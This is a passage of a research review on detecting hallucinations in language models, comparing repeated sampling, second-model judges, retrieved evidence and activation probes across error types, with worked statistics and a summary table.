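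Grading mistakes may account for part of the fall. An answer counted as wrong unless it contained the reference answer, so a valid alternative could be marked wrong. On TriviaQA, 205 of Llama's answers and 98 of GPT-4o's were marked wrong. Suppose 30 of these for each model were actually correct, and a detector scored them like any other correct answer. If the detector's true AUROC were 0.80, its measured AUROC would be 0.76 for Llama and 0.71 for GPT-4o.

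Chauhan's main evidence for the grid comes from wrong answers on which the judges and the consistency checks disagree. For Llama on PopQA, 72% of these disagreements were in the two cells where the answer stays the same. The grid's cells use the same threshold as the consistency check, so these must be errors that the judge flagged and the consistency check missed.

For GPT-4o on PopQA, however, 70% of the disagreements (about 55 of the model's 152 errors) were in the Confabulation cell, where the consistency check flagged the error and the judge missed it. Chauhan counts this as support too, saying that consistency can't help in this cell, but according to the grid it can.

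The study also doesn't report what share of entrenched errors the judges caught, which is the figure a developer would most want. The Entrenched cell held 87% of Llama's answers about popular subjects, but this isn't an error rate because the cell percentages include correct answers. Chauhan chose the thresholds using the correctness labels, but this matters less because choosing them on separate questions changed which cell was largest in only one of 12 comparisons.

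Combining checks usually helped. For GPT-4o on held-out PopQA questions, the best judge alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 for a weighted average of the three best detectors.

### Questions nobody can answer

A model may answer a question even when nobody knows the answer, such as what Julius Caesar dreamed on a particular night. Under Chauhan's grading, 88% to 93% of replies to the unanswerable questions in SelfAware were fabrications, and no kind of detector did much better than chance on these questions. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 detectors scored below 0.5. P(True) scored lowest, at 0.33, down from 0.68 on TriviaQA.

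These scores compare the fabrications with the few replies in which the models admitted ignorance: 36 from Llama, 47 from GPT-4o and 60 from Gemini. A reply counted as correct only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I don't know", so one that sensibly explained the problem in other words would have counted as a fabrication. Flagging every reply without a listed phrase would have earned a perfect score. P(True) may have done so badly because it estimates whether a proposed answer is true, and "I don't know" doesn't propose one.

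Chauhan places most of the replies in the Entrenched cell, but for GPT-4o and Gemini this depends on a consistency measure that didn't work. The measure was based on word-for-word matches, and every reply scored zero, which the threshold classed as consistent. The result shows that about 72% of GPT-4o's replies and 71% of Gemini's had high token probability, but not that the samples agreed.

Chauhan recommends that systems identify such questions before scoring the answers, then decline them or search for information. This seems sensible, since no combination of detectors scored above 0.61 on them.

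### How independent is a second model?

A second model is useful as a check only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second comparison of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even if they had different developers and architectures.

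Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found between two models' self-consistent errors. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the models had to choose from a few options. Tan and colleagues started from all the questions on which one model repeated an error, including those the other got right. They also used open-ended questions and required the second model to repeat the same error consistently.

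Both figures could be true of the same pair of models. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors and the other gets 60 of those questions right. If the second model gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the other 40, the two share 24 errors. If it repeats 40% of those 24 answers in every sample, the overlap by the stricter measure is 9.6%. The 24% figure matters more to someone using the second model as a check, because a single matching answer is enough to hide an error.

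Shared errors also distort a judge's scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

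$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% and $\rho$ is 0.3, 8.8% of false claims pass both models. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%, but halving each model's share to 10% with $\rho$ still at 0.3 reduces it to 3.7%.

Gorbett and colleagues' results for 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters fit this pattern. They used two types of probe to read each model's judgement from its activations. With one type, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker is therefore likely to help more than one that is merely unrelated.

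Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share an error without knowing the facts. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they are both wrong about one of them. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, and this check exposed at least 2% to 11%. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

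Adding more judges brings little benefit when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

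The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed about many of the items, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings.

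A second model can also help detect errors without being asked whether the answer is correct. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) runs the first model's answer through a second model and measures the probability the second model assigns to each token. In the paper's example, Llama 3 8B confidently answers that the US entered the Second World War in 1942, but Qwen2.5 7B assigns "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this method had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's entropy.

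The benefit varied widely between pairs of models. When Qwen2.5 7B checked OLMo 7B on MMLU, the score rose from 0.50 with OLMo's own entropy to 0.90. When Llama 3 8B checked Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA without supporting passages, the score fell from 0.82 with Qwen's own entropy to 0.75.

### What outside evidence adds

Documents can supply facts that neither the answering model nor the judge model has learned. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested facts that had changed recently, excluding any change announced before February 2026. It reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, without a search, answered only 24 of 103 open questions correctly. A judge model with equally old training data would lack the same facts.

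Evidence can also help with older facts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) compared models that saw only a claim with models that also saw passages known to be relevant. The passages raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on the FEVEROUS dataset but made only a modest difference on the HOVER dataset. A real search would sometimes find the wrong passages or none, so the gains would probably be smaller.

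Checking a claim against outside evidence often doesn't settle whether it is true. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected web pages. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted about 1%, and was insufficient for 30.5%. A checker that flagged only contradicted claims would pass nearly everything, while one that flagged all unsupported claims would also flag many that are true but obscure.

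A model that checks claims against evidence may also ignore that evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Wang and Stevenson, 2026) found that off-the-shelf models relied more on what they had learned in training than on the evidence supplied. Such a model can score well on familiar claims and still repeat a falsehood that the evidence corrects. Wang and Stevenson trained models to rely more on the evidence by showing them cases where it was altered or missing.

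But relying on evidence can lead to errors when the evidence is wrong. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tested a method for weighing retrieved evidence against a model's own knowledge. With this method, GPT-4o-mini judged 67% of claims correctly when the evidence was correct and 55% when it was incorrect. *ReliableRAG* (2026) reports that two existing methods for handling unreliable documents became substantially less accurate as the share of misinformation grew.

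Retrieving more pages doesn't help if most of them repeat the same falsehood. Suppose 60% of the relevant pages contain it, and a checker follows the majority of the pages it retrieves. If the pages are chosen independently, the checker accepts the falsehood 68% of the time with five pages and 79% of the time with 15.

*Attacks by Content* (2025) points out that misleading documents from different sources often cluster, so agreement between websites may not be independent confirmation. It recommends searching databases of earlier fact-checks, which works well because misleading claims tend to recur. Curated sources, such as the knowledge graph used to screen medical answers, offer similar protection but cover fewer subjects.

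### What the activations retain

A model's activations may contain signs of error that don't show up in its answers or token probabilities. Llama 3 8B computes its activations in 32 layers, and the last one feeds directly into the token probabilities. Chauhan trained a probe on each of four layers, using TriviaQA answers labelled correct or incorrect, and tested the probes on the unanswerable questions. The table gives the AUROCs.

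| Layer | New TriviaQA questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The last layer was the best on trivia and the worst on unanswerable questions. Layers 8 and 24 retained some signal, but only layer 8 (range 0.51 to 0.73) was reliably above chance after a correction for testing four layers. These results again depend on 36 replies that expressed ignorance. The probes read the activations at the end of each reply, so they may have detected the reply's wording rather than the model's knowledge.

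Probes also lose accuracy on subjects they weren't trained on. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to find false claims that two models had both accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets. Using both models' activations worked no better than using those of the better single model, so the probe was detecting signs of error in one model rather than a sign specific to shared error.

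If wrong answers in a test are worded differently from correct ones, a probe's high score may come from the wording rather than the activations. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks for this by comparing each probe with a baseline that uses only the text. It treats an advantage of less than 0.05 as a possible artifact of how the test was built.

### What any detector can learn from examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked what a detector could achieve with unlimited time and computing power. Their set-up has many possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it, and the detector doesn't know which world is real. It sees true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a language model produces a given statement. After each example, it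 guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement, and it succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point onwards.

They prove that this is possible exactly when an algorithm could work out from the same examples which world is real. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that, for most collections of worlds, no algorithm can work that out.

True examples can't rule out a world in which more statements are true. Suppose the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown limit. The language model produces every number. The detector first sees only "1" as a true example, repeatedly, and must eventually flag the model because the limit might be 1. The examples then move to "2" until the detector flags the model again, then to "3", and so on. If this continues forever, every number appears as an example, so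 all of them are true and the model never hallucinated. But the detector has flagged it infinitely many times and never settled on the right answer.

Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, where the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. Their claim that detection is impossible here is mistaken, because the unknown number is itself a true statement. Once it appears, it is the smallest number the detector has seen, so the detector can identify which statements are true. This error does not affect the theorem.

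Labelled errors remove the difficulty. If every statement eventually appears with a correct label, the detector can flag the model once it finds that the model produces a statement labelled false. In the example with a limit, if the limit is 5, the "false" label on "6" shows that the model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every collection of worlds.

This guarantee is weak in practice, because the method recognises only errors that someone has already labelled, and the theorem doesn't specify how many labels are enough. The guarantee also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular answer is wrong. The detector has no access to the model's probabilities, so the theorem doesn't prove anything about semantic entropy. Still, the theorem supports training probes on labelled errors, and such probes did better than the training-free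 methods on self-consistent errors.

### Matching checks to errors

The table compares four checks on six types of error, with AUROCs where available. "Measured" means an experiment tested the check on that type of error. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the check works or from related results. The figures for changing and repeated errors come from Tan and colleagues, whose second-model check also uses the first model's activations. The figures for unanswerable questions come from Chauhan. For unclear questions, asking the user or testing clarified versions is likely to work better than any of these checks.

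| Type of error | Repeated sampling | Second model | Outside evidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that changes between samples | 0.82–0.92 (measured) | 0.89–0.98 (measured) | Good if sources cover the fact (inferred) | 0.86–0.96 (measured) |
| Same wrong answer in every sample | 0.36–0.54 (measured) | 0.81–0.93 (measured) | Good if sources are accurate (inferred) | 0.75–0.86 (measured) |
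| Falsehood common in training text | Weak (inferred) | Weak if the models learned from similar text (inferred) | Good only if reliable sources prevail (inferred) | Usually accepts implanted falsehoods (measured) |
| Missed physical constraint | 33 of 53 models wrong all ten times on the car-wash question (measured) | 42 of 53 models wrong on the first attempt (measured) | Little help with unfamiliar situations (inferred) | May not transfer from factual questions (inferred) |
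| Confident answer to an unclear question | About 0.71 for two models (measured) | May choose the same reading (inferred) | Can't show what the user meant (inferred) | 0.71–0.73 for detecting ambiguity in one model (measured) |
| Answer to an unanswerable question | 0.50–0.59 at best (measured) | 0.53–0.58 at best (measured) | Lack of evidence is a reason to decline (inferred) | 0.43–0.63, depending on the layer (measured) |
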